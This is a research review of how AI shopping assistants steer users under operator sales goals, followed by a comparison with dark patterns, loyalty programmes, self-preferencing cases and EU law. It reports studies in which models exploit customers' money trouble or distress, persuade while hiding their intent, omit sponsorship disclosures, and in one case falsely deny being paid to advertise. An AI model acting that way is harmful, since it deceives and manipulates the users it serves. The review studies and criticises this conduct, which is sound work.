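Twelve of them also used the customer's distress or money trouble to support it. In the open-weight models, the stated goal raised the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6 points. Other weaknesses had no such effect. The open-weight models were slightly less exploitative toward customers who admitted to knowing little than toward those who claimed some knowledge, and having nobody to ask made no difference.

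When a customer was short of money, the usual tactic was to present the cost as a saving or an investment. In one scenario, a waiter asked whether to finish a ten-day course of antibiotics, and the operator's goal was for him to stop on day four. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sympathised about his finances and called the remaining pills "mostly just an expensive precaution".

This seems to contradict the flight experiments, in which models recommended the sponsored flight less often to poorer customers. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Wu and colleagues counted how often a model recommended the sponsored flight, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted replies that used the customer's situation as an argument. A model can try to sell to poorer customers less often and still use their poverty as an argument when it does.

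The effect of a user's money trouble also depends on what the assistant is promoting. In some of the scenarios by Jiang and colleagues, the goal was to sell a costlier or faster option. In the others, it was to get the user to skip a protective step, such as an independent inspection of a used car. Money trouble raised exploitation by 5.7 points for the first kind of goal and by 12.7 points for the second. Being short of money is a more natural reason to go without something than to pay more for it. The headphone buyer's €80 limit might likewise protect them from a €180 pair but help an operator talk them into a cheap pair with no warranty.

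Some models resisted the sales goal. GPT-4.1 mini pushed it in 66.9% of replies and GPT-5.4 mini in 31.3%, while GPT-6.1-sol did not exceed 2.1% under any instruction, close to its 1.4% rate without a goal. When the operator told GPT-5.4 mini to sell seat selection for $120, it advised a customer short of money not to pay. A developer can therefore build a model that largely ignores such goals, although the newest Gemini model in the study showed no sign of ignoring them, and the study included no Claude models.

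If a model doesn't follow sales instructions, the operator can switch to one that follows them more readily. The operator could also use selective recall or reframing, which don't require a sales instruction. Nobody seems to have tested whether GPT-6.1-sol would then recommend the sponsor's product.

Each reply in this dataset answers a single message about an invented situation with two options. The two models that labelled the replies agreed only moderately on whether a reply exploited somebody, which is a matter of judgement. They agreed much more on whether a reply promoted the sales goal at all.

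### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues tried four short additions to the user's message, to find out whether customers could defend themselves. The figures are the share of trials in which the assistant still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Added to the message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| A request to act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
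| A request to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| A request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| A request to list all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The result held with all three classifiers. An operator's system prompt telling GPT-4o to act only for the customer lowered the sponsored rate from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table lowered it to zero. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials, even when the system prompt told them to put the customer first.

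The paper's title credits the table, but the most effective request also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone brought the open-weight models down to 2.4%. When two flights are similar, it leaves the model almost nothing to decide. The study didn't test a request for a table without the instruction, so the table's own effect is unknown.

A headphone buyer can't rely on price in the same way, because the cheapest pair may hurt to wear. The buyer could still ask for a table comparing price, comfort and noise cancelling, and would at least see that the sponsored pair costs €180. But the assistant fills in the table, and in a real shop it usually also chooses which products to list, whereas in the experiment the model was given both flights. The buyer won't see a product that the assistant never listed or a complaint about Brand X that selective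 recall has removed.

The buyer also has to know that asking helps. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching this in schools, and expect price-comparison services to protect many other people. They make an exception for payday loans, because somebody in financial distress can't shop around.

### Do people follow the advice?

A biased recommendation does no harm if people ignore it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. The software marked a fifth of the products at random as sponsored, so people who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The experiment had five versions:

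| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes all neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

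The detection score measures how many of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Most participants noticed no bias and so scored zero. With the ordinary persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

Moving from search to chat did not by itself significantly change sales of sponsored books. Sales jumped when the chatbot argued for those books. Hiding its intention to promote them lowered sales by about 20 points, but the chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than search did, and fewer than one person in ten could tell which books it had promoted.

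The five models in the experiment did not differ significantly, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had been among the more protective models in the flight tests. The instruction to persuade was firmer than in those tests, and the sponsored books weren't obviously worse than the others. A model that won't overcharge a customer may still promote one novel over another.

The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, so praise could not explain why only some conversations ended with the user choosing one. Adding caveats to the rival books and describing them briefly and without enthusiasm were better predictors of a sponsored choice. These are correlations, because the experiment did not control when the chatbots did either.

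After revealing which books were sponsored, the researchers let participants reconsider the choice between their book and a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points in the group with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The researchers call these declines modest, but only 30% to 39% of participants had initially kept their book, so a 5-point drop amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had.

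In every group, more than 60% of people preferred one dollar to the book they had just chosen. They can't have cared very much which book it was, which is a weakness of the experiment because people who don't care are easy to sway. Zac and Gal's participants could keep any money they didn't spend, and the steering chatbot raised their spending by only a little over €1.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included options that were clearly bad for the user. Their 233 participants made decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that resembled an online scam, one that exceeded the budget and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription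 fees. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

Some of the assistants had a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for getting the user to prefer one particular harmful option. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with such an assistant and 28% with a neutral one, though the paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%. For personal problems, the rates were 42% and 13%. Adding a list of psychological tactics to the instructions did not significantly increase switching, so an operator would need no expertise in manipulation.

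Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 87% described the assistant with only a hidden objective as helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant. Jiang and colleagues, summarizing a later version of the study, report that the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold.

The participants were playing a role with somebody else's budget, so a bad choice cost them nothing.

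### Labels and warnings

Labels are the standard remedy for hidden advertising, but the book experiment gives them little support. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels together reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the paper's standard errors are consistent with anything from a rise of about 1 point to a drop of about 12. But even a 12-point drop would leave nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book.

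The labels did help people identify the promoted books, doubling the detection score to 35.1%. The researchers suggest that shoppers noticed a book was sponsored but did not conclude that the chatbot's arguments for it were biased. The chatbots' persuasive tactics hardly changed with labels, except that some chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Many people don't notice the label on ads in a chatbot's answers. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers, and had 179 people use it for about half an hour. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an ad. *Ads That Talk Back*, the same researchers' presentation of the study, reports that 51.7% of participants noticed the disclosure. Between two and four people clicked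 on it, depending on the account of the study.

People tried to deal with the ads by talking to the chatbot. One typed "Remove the portion about Nike, please." Another asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, was told it wasn't, and later felt lied to. A disclosure is therefore safer in the interface around the chat, where the model can't control it, but it has to be much more visible than a small link.

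Labels can also have a downside for the operator. Tang and colleagues found that participants who saw the disclosure trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions, although the study measured opinions and not purchases. Operators therefore have a reason to keep labels inconspicuous. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, models did not mention the sponsorship in most cases, even though they had not been told to conceal it. The researchers think this omission could break US rules on deceptive advertising.

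AI shopping agents may react to labels more strongly than people do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites research in which these agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" but favoured items the platform had endorsed. If so, a platform could replace the label with an endorsement.

### Does personal targeting work?

An operator that uses a profile to sell headphones assumes that a pitch based on personal facts works better than the same pitch without them. A proper test would compare two similar groups who are pitched the same product, with personal facts used for only one group. None of the studies of shoppers described here made this comparison.

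Of these experiments, the one by Tang and colleagues came closest to using a real user profile. As participants typed, the software inferred and recorded their demographics, interests and personality, then used them to tailor the ads. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than the one without ads. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, added that many participants felt the chatbot had influenced their decisions, and some said they had completely "outsourced" them.

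But every group that saw ads saw targeted ones, so the ratings could be due entirely to the concrete product suggestions, which many people like, rather than to the profile. The profiles were also based on at most 30 minutes of chat, and Tang and colleagues expect that longer use would have made the targeting more personal.

Sabour and colleagues gave every assistant, including the neutral one, the participant's scores from a short personality questionnaire. They therefore measured the effect of a hidden objective when the assistant knows someone's personality, but not the effect of adding the personality scores. In the purchase scenarios, participants with lower self-esteem made slightly more harmful choices. Participants who were unemployed or trusted AI also tended to make more harmful choices, but these associations were not statistically significant.

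That only weakly supports the idea that a profile can predict who will follow bad advice, although records of behaviour might predict it better than a personality questionnaire does.

In the book experiment, the chatbots tailored their arguments to the shopper 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Conversations with more of this tailoring were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. However, people who enjoyed the chat may have both revealed more about themselves and been easier to persuade.

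Studies of persuasion outside shopping have compared personal and generic messages more directly, with mixed results. Jiang and colleagues review evidence that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and that personalised messages written by language models outperformed generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 that political messages targeted at individuals were little more persuasive than a generic message.

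The political result may not apply to shopping. Knowing a voter's age and party is little help in predicting which argument on taxes would change their mind, but the headphone buyer's profile lists what the product has to do. Mentioning noise cancelling to someone who wants it should therefore help to sell a pair that has it.

This advantage shrinks when buyers state their requirements in the question. If a tailored pitch sells more headphones because they suit the buyer, the assistant is using the profile properly. To distinguish this from steering, the experiments would need to include sponsored products that fit the buyer badly.

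An operator that already stores user profiles pays almost nothing to use them, so even one extra sale per hundred conversations may be profitable. No experiment of ordinary size could detect an effect that small.

### A sales goal combined with a stored profile

The experiments differ in what the assistant knew about the person and in what the researchers compared:

| Study | Personal information | Compared with no sales goal? | Compared with different or no personal information? |
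|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Occupation or income, in the current request | No | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | One sentence in the current message | Yes | Yes |
| *Commercial Persuasion* | Whatever the shopper typed | Partly, since the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Personality scores from a questionnaire | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Profile inferred from up to 30 minutes of chat | Yes | No |

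Measuring steering through a profile requires both comparisons. Only Jiang and colleagues made both, and their customers disclosed the relevant fact in the same message as the question. None of these studies used a profile that had built up over months. Wu and colleagues list memory among the features whose effect on conflicts of interest still needs measuring. No published experiment appears to combine a long-lived profile with a sales goal, though the field moves fast and one could easily have been missed.

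Studies of memory do not give the assistant a sales goal. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a stored preference misleads an assistant's recommendation. A model fails a case if it favours the option that matches the user's known taste when decisive evidence supports another. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compares agents with and without memory over 20 sessions, and finds that users grow more satisfied over time with the agents that have memory. Researchers could add a sponsor to either design.

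For now, one can only infer how far the existing results apply to profiles. Much of what they show about model behavior probably does apply. The model receives stored lines as ordinary text, so a model that exploits "money is extremely tight" in a message may well exploit the same words in a profile. Dabas and colleagues found that stored traits can influence decisions, with traits such as impatience worsening performance on professional tasks. The effect could be weaker than in a message, because the line is one among dozens and models sometimes overlook relevant stored preferences.

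People's reactions are harder to predict. A user who has just said that money is tight may notice if the assistant immediately uses that to sell them something. If they said it months ago, they may not realise that the sales argument is based on it, or they may find it unsettling that the assistant remembers.

The effects of repeated use are also uncertain. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes how an assistant that keeps favouring certain brands could gradually change what its users want, but the argument is theoretical and has no data behind it. The book experiment lasted one session of about 11 minutes. Its researchers point out that trust built up over many sessions could make a chatbot more persuasive, but that experience could also make shoppers more sceptical. The effect probably depends on whether a shopper's earlier recommendations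 were good.

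## What dark patterns and loyalty programmes show

Shops steered customers for decades before AI assistants existed, and two of their methods resemble steering through a stored profile. Dark patterns are interface designs that lead people into choices they would not otherwise make. In loyalty programmes, shops record what members buy and use that record to decide which offers to send them. The loyalty record is more like a preference profile, but dark patterns are better documented as a way of working against customers.

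### Dark patterns on shopping websites

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used a program to visit about 11,000 popular English-language shopping websites. The program opened product pages, added products to the cart and went to the checkout, saving text from the pages along the way. The researchers then used software to group similar text and searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites visited. More popular sites were more likely to have them.

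The true share must be higher, because the method covers only text and would miss a pale "decline" button next to a bright "accept" one. The researchers classed a minority of the patterns, 234 on 183 sites, as deceptive. A typical deception would be a limited-time discount that restarts whenever the shopper reloads the page.

Many shops got these designs ready-made from outside companies. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 such suppliers, two of which openly advertised features for deceptive messages. Shops that run an assistant often buy its model and memory software from outside suppliers too, so one supplier's biased ranker could reach many shops. This is an inference, and nobody has found such a product on sale.

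Researchers still use this kind of count. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, collected 186,000 ad addresses from news websites over five months and looked for problematic advertorials, which are misleading ads that imitate news articles. About one in three news sites carried ads that led to them. Many of these pages disclosed that they were advertising, but in type so small or pale that readers could easily miss it. Visitors from the United States encountered 2.5 times as many distinct advertorial domains as visitors from the EU. The team could measure that difference by visiting the same sites from several places, but this method would not be enough if each page depended on a reader's private history.

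### How much the designs change what people do

A design that many shops use probably works, but its popularity isn't proof, as Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator. Luguri and Strahilevitz had therefore run an experiment, which they reported in the paper behind the talk, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Participants resembled the population of American adults who are online. After they had spent about ten minutes answering questions, the researchers offered them an identity theft protection service that was free at first and had a monthly fee later.

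| Version | How people could refuse | Signed up |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | A plain "Decline" button | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | An "Other options" button, then a request for a reason | 26% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | The same, plus several screens of information with a forced wait | 42% |

In the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers took no payments and explained the experiment afterwards. Tripling the monthly fee had little effect on how many people signed up.

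The aggressive version made people angry and the mild one did not, so a company that cares about its reputation has reason to choose the mild one. Mild designs also worked better on people with less education. A company usually shows everyone the same screens on its website, so it has to accept that an aggressive design will anger some customers. An operator with stored profiles could use aggressive designs only on the users it expects not to complain, as in the earlier example with tolerant and wary buyers.

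A second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns one at a time. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not increase sales. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found similar results on real websites, using a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices people saw. Putting the other options behind an extra click raised consent the most, and changes to colour or size had less effect. These results are preliminary, and people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern.

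Both studies suggest that an operator gains more by hiding alternatives than by praising its own product. The book experiment partly fits this, since playing down rival books predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. Selective recall hides things more thoroughly than a cookie notice does. Someone who wants to refuse cookies knows that refusing must be possible and can look for the option, whereas the headphone buyer doesn't know that the assistant has left out the complaint about Brand X.

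These effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for assistants. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants dealt with an unfamiliar company only once, and many signed up by accident or to get the survey over with. An assistant gives its users reasons for a choice, and the users may agree with those reasons.

### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their knowledge and then made it hard to leave. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that shoppers who didn't want Prime had to press a button such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and members who wanted to cancel had to get through a process that Amazon called "Iliad". According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the complaint alleged that about 35 million people had been enrolled without knowing it.

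The trial opened in September 2025, and Amazon settled two days later for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The order runs for ten years and requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt, and that Amazon says it works hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

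The $2.5 billion settlement works out to about $71 for each of the 35 million people, or less than five months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Some of them must have paid for longer than that. A company that expected a settlement of this size, years later and only if it was caught, might still have found the design worthwhile.

Internal documents made the case much stronger. The FTC quotes an employee who said that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world", and another comment calling unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". People inside a large company can object to a practice and still see it continue, which is a reason to doubt that concern for reputation alone would stop an operator from steering users' choices.

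The case is a less useful guide to how regulators would prove or remedy steering by an assistant. Anyone could photograph the "Free Shipping" button as evidence, and the FTC could require a better one. If an assistant ignores a user's budget when it selects options, the user has no visible evidence of the omission, and changing a button wouldn't fix it.

### Why conversations are harder to catalogue

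The method of Mathur and colleagues works because dark patterns repeat. Buttons meant to shame people into accepting an offer often begin with "No thanks", so software can group hundreds of them and a researcher can quickly judge them together. Most visitors also see much the same page. Regulators can then add the pattern to a list of banned practices, and shops know what to remove.

An assistant writes a new answer for each user, and the same sentence can be good advice for one person and a sales trick for another. "This pair costs more, but it will last" is reasonable advice for somebody who has €200 to spend, but for the buyer with the €80 limit, it may be the result of a ranker that dropped the limit because a sponsor was paying. A list of banned sentences can't distinguish these cases. To judge the answer, an investigator needs the profile, the lines that reached the model and the reference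 recommendation.

Researchers can still catalogue tactics that recur in many conversations. In the customer-service experiments by Jiang and colleagues, for example, models often presented a cost as a saving or an investment. *DarkBench* (2025) was an early attempt at a general catalogue for chatbots. It tested 14 models on 660 questions, each likely to provoke one of six dark patterns, and used other models to judge the answers. People wrote descriptions of the patterns and some example questions, and language models produced the rest of the questions.

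In *DarkBench*, the judges found a dark pattern in about 48% of the conversations. One of the six categories is brand bias, in which a chatbot favours its developer's own products. The most common, at 79%, was sneaking, in which a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to reword. Reframing changes the meaning of a preference in the same way. However, the questions were designed to provoke these faults. The models also had no sales goal from an operator and no stored profile, so *DarkBench* measures their default behaviour. The flight and customer-service experiments are newer and do include a sales goal, but they cover fewer kinds of dark pattern.

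Evidence of a dark pattern on a web page also tends to last longer than evidence of steering in a conversation. A shop usually leaves a dark pattern up for weeks so that every visitor sees it. An operator could change the weight in its ranker for an afternoon, and the only record would be in its own logs.

### What European law covers now and what it may cover

The EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, applies to assistants as it does to any other way of selling. It bans a list of practices in all circumstances, but for anything not on the list, regulators have to show in each case that the practice was unfair. The Digital Services Act specifically bans manipulative interfaces, but the ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers.

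The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The proposal keeps the directive's list of outright bans. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the list would then have 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. These include false impressions of scarcity and wording that makes a refusal look like the wrong choice. The Commission could add more dark patterns without a new law. This suits designs that recur from page to page, for the reasons given above.

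Four other articles matter more for steering users' choices through a profile. The rules in the table come mainly from EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The last column is an inference.

| Article | Proposed rule | Probable effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Traders may not run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | Could cover an assistant, if courts count its answers as part of the interface |
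| 12 | No ads based on profiling for people known to be minors, or using specially protected data such as health | Leaves most stored wishes and budgets available for advertising |
| 13 | No harmful prices based on profiling for people known to be minors or vulnerable | Covers prices, so a biased recommendation at the normal price escapes it |
| 26 | Software that can make contracts for a consumer must disclose payments and conflicts of interest | Covers shopping agents, but probably not assistants that can only recommend |

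Under Article 26, users choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. Suppose the headphone buyer lets an agent buy any suitable pair under €80 without asking. If the agent's provider would earn a commission on Brand Y, the agent must stop, disclose this and get the buyer's consent, whatever the buyer chose earlier. Legal 500 concludes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking, which would give companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest.

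Dolejš reports that the lawyer Christoph Busch welcomes these rules as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents". In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of experts' reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch says the proposal closes gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. He is hardly impartial about this part, because the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on agents.

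The article would leave several gaps. The buyer would learn about the commission but not that the software had ignored their complaint about Brand X. In the book experiment, labels and a warning did little to reduce sponsored choices, though a pause before each purchase might do more. Financial services fall outside Article 26, and insurance is among the products for which users are least likely to discover bad advice themselves. It is also unclear what counts as a conflict of interest when a shop's assistant sells the shop's own products, which have different profit margins.

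Experts disagree about how well the proposal protects people in difficulty. Its test of vulnerability mentions disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is more critical, arguing that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person reacts to selling, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them. A customer who writes that money is extremely tight may not meet the test, even though models with a sales goal exploited that remark.

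She also objects that the proposal leaves too much work to users, for instance by letting them switch off addictive features instead of requiring companies to leave them off. The same objection applies to profiles, which users can inspect and correct if they take the trouble. But she credits the proposal with benefits, citing the Commission's estimate that it would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year.

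None of this is law yet, and Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force and, under the published timetable, be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

The United Kingdom has taken a quicker route by applying existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. According to the law firm Ashurst, consumer law applies equally whether a person or an AI system misleads the customer, and the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover.

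### How a loyalty card produces a profile

A loyalty card, app or phone number lets a shop link separate purchases to one member. The shop's analysts can then work out how often the member visits, which brands they stick to and whether they wait for discounts. Software uses these patterns to estimate which offer would change what the member buys. The shop then records whether the member uses the offer, which improves the next estimate.

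*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Charles Duhigg, New York Times Magazine, 2012) describes how a statistician at the American retailer Target found about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and certain supplements, that together indicated whether a customer was pregnant. Target wanted to send pregnant customers coupons for baby products before they settled on another shop. Some women were disturbed to receive them, so Target mixed the baby coupons with offers for things like lawnmowers to make the selection look random, and the customers then used the coupons.

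Target's mixture is a documented case of a company disguising what it had inferred about its customers because doing so increased sales. An assistant could do the same by not mentioning the stored preference that led to its recommendation.

Loyalty records also bring in money from other companies. The supermarket chain Kroger owns a data company, 84.51°, which uses purchase histories to choose offers for members and to help makers of food and household goods reach likely buyers. These clients generally pay to advertise to groups of shoppers and to learn whether the ads led to sales. OpenAI's advertisers similarly target an audience without seeing who is in it.

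Consumer Reports investigated Kroger in 2025 and helped shoppers request the data the company held on them. Besides purchases, the records contained guesses about things like income and education, some of which were wrong. Shoppers who got their records could check the guesses but couldn't see how these had affected their offers. ChatGPT users are in much the same position with their memory entries.

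### Members do save money

In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a review of loyalty prices, the lower prices that supermarkets offer to anyone with the shop's card. It analysed about 50,000 products on loyalty promotions and found that 92% offered a genuine saving on the usual price, although many shoppers suspected that supermarkets raised their normal prices to make the card look generous. Members could save an average of 17% to 25% on these products at the five supermarkets it examined.

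This is good evidence that a company can collect data about its customers and still save them money at the till. It doesn't show that these were the best deals available, and the CMA advised people to keep comparing shops. It is also limited evidence about personal offers, because a loyalty price is the same for every member and the shop needs no purchase history to set it. The shop benefits from the history in other ways, such as choosing coupons and selling advertising.

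It is harder to tell how much membership itself changes what people buy. Amazon Prime members spend more and shop more often than non-members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*, but people who already shop a lot have the most to gain from joining. For the same reason, an operator couldn't prove its profiles increase sales by showing that people with long profiles buy more.

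### From personal offers to personal prices

Shops clearly use purchase records to choose offers. Whether they also set the basic price for each person is a separate question, and the public evidence on it is much thinner:

| Practice | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing a member's coupons from their purchases | Documented, and shops advertise it |
| Selling access to groups of members | Documented |
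| Showing people different prices for the same product at the same time | Documented in tests on the delivery service Instacart |
| Setting one member's basic grocery price from that member's own record | Suspected, with no clear public proof |

FTC staff published initial findings on what the commission calls surveillance pricing in January 2025. They had studied documents from companies that sell pricing software and advice. Together, these companies had at least 250 clients. Their tools could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. The staff described mostly hypothetical uses to protect business secrets. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results.

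In that example, the shop changes which thermometers the parent sees first but not their prices, so this is steering rather than personalised pricing. The findings show that companies sell tools for both, but not that a particular shop charged a particular person more.

The Instacart tests came closer to individual pricing. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a policy group, had hundreds of volunteers look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. Most of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The study could not determine why a given person saw a given price.

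Kroger denies using surveillance pricing. The dispute is partly about wording. If two members buy the same coffee and only one has a €1 coupon, they pay different prices. Shops call this a discount for the member with the coupon, while Consumer Reports suggested in a headline that the other member may be paying more than their neighbours. Both descriptions are accurate. The member without the coupon loses out if the normal price would be lower without coupons, but a receipt can't show whether it would.

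New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has, since November 2025, required most businesses that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Insurers are among the exceptions. The National Retail Federation challenged the law as compelled speech, arguing among other things that it would cast suspicion on ordinary loyalty discounts, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

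The notice may make shoppers suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm raised or lowered their price. The law also wouldn't require a notice in the headphone example, where an assistant uses the buyer's profile to recommend a €79 pair over a better one at €60. If everybody pays those prices, no algorithm has set a personal price.

### What a loyalty card doesn't record

A shop's records show that the headphone buyer returned a Brand X pair, and the assistant's profile also includes the reason, which is that the pair hurt. When somebody stops buying wine, the shop has to guess whether they are pregnant, short of money or shopping elsewhere, but they may have told their assistant why. Knowing the reason lets an assistant give better advice, and it also lets an operator choose an argument that the user would find convincing.

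An assistant's operator often has worse information than a supermarket about what people do. A supermarket with a loyalty programme learns at the till whether its offer worked. The operator of an assistant that recommends headphones may never find out whether the user bought them, unless the shop reports the sale or the purchase happens in the chat. The supermarket may therefore be better at predicting how somebody will respond to an offer, even though it knows far less about why.

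It also usually costs less to influence people through an assistant than through a loyalty programme. A shop usually has to offer a member something, such as €1 off, to get them to switch coffee brands. The member can see the offer, knows the shop wants the sale and keeps the euro. An assistant can get the same person to switch with a sentence about taste, which costs the operator almost nothing and gives the user no discount. The savings the CMA found are therefore a poor reason to expect that users will share in the profits of steering.

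Most people also know that a coupon is an advertisement. But they ask an assistant for advice because they want the comparing done for them, so they have less reason to be sceptical of what it recommends. A pharmacist who earns a commission on one brand of vitamins would be a closer comparison than a supermarket, but the pharmacist doesn't have a written record of what each customer has said over several years.

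## What search self-preferencing cases show

Search engines and online marketplaces resemble an AI assistant more closely than a loyalty programme does, because people use them to find out what to buy. Some of the companies that run them also sell their own products or services, and a company that ranks these above its rivals' for reasons other than merit is self-preferencing. Like a recommendation, a ranking can favour the company that produces it without containing a false statement, so it matters how investigators have proved the bias.

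### How much position matters

The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) announced its decision against Google's shopping service. It reports that on desktop computers, the ten unpaid results on Google's first page received about 95% of all clicks on unpaid results, and the top result received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%.

The figures don't prove that position itself affects clicks, since a good search engine puts the best results at the top. A better test is to move a result and change nothing else. When the first result moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks. A website that had been getting 350 of every 1,000 clicks would get about 175, with the same content and prices.

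More clicks don't necessarily mean more purchases, though. In the book experiment described earlier, people using an ordinary search with sponsored books at the top bought only slightly more of them than they would have by choosing at random. Position may affect what people look at more than what they choose, at least when it is easy to look further down the list. The difference hardly mattered to the companies in the Google case, because they depended on visits.

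### Google Shopping

A comparison shopping service collects offers from many online shops and sends the user to a seller. Google launched one in Europe in 2004 under the name Froogle. It did badly, and according to an internal document from 2006, "Froogle simply doesn't work".

From 2008, Google showed results from its own service in boxes with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the page, while rival services could appear only as plain blue links. Google's "adjustment algorithms", including Panda, tended to push those links down. Google exempted its own service from these algorithms. On average, even the best-placed rival appeared on page four.

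Traffic to Google's service then grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany, though from a low base because the service had been failing. Certain rivals suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. These losses are better evidence than Google's growth, and the Commission concluded that only the demotions could explain such abrupt drops. Its evidence included 1.7 billion search queries, company documents, click experiments and questionnaires to several hundred firms. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion.

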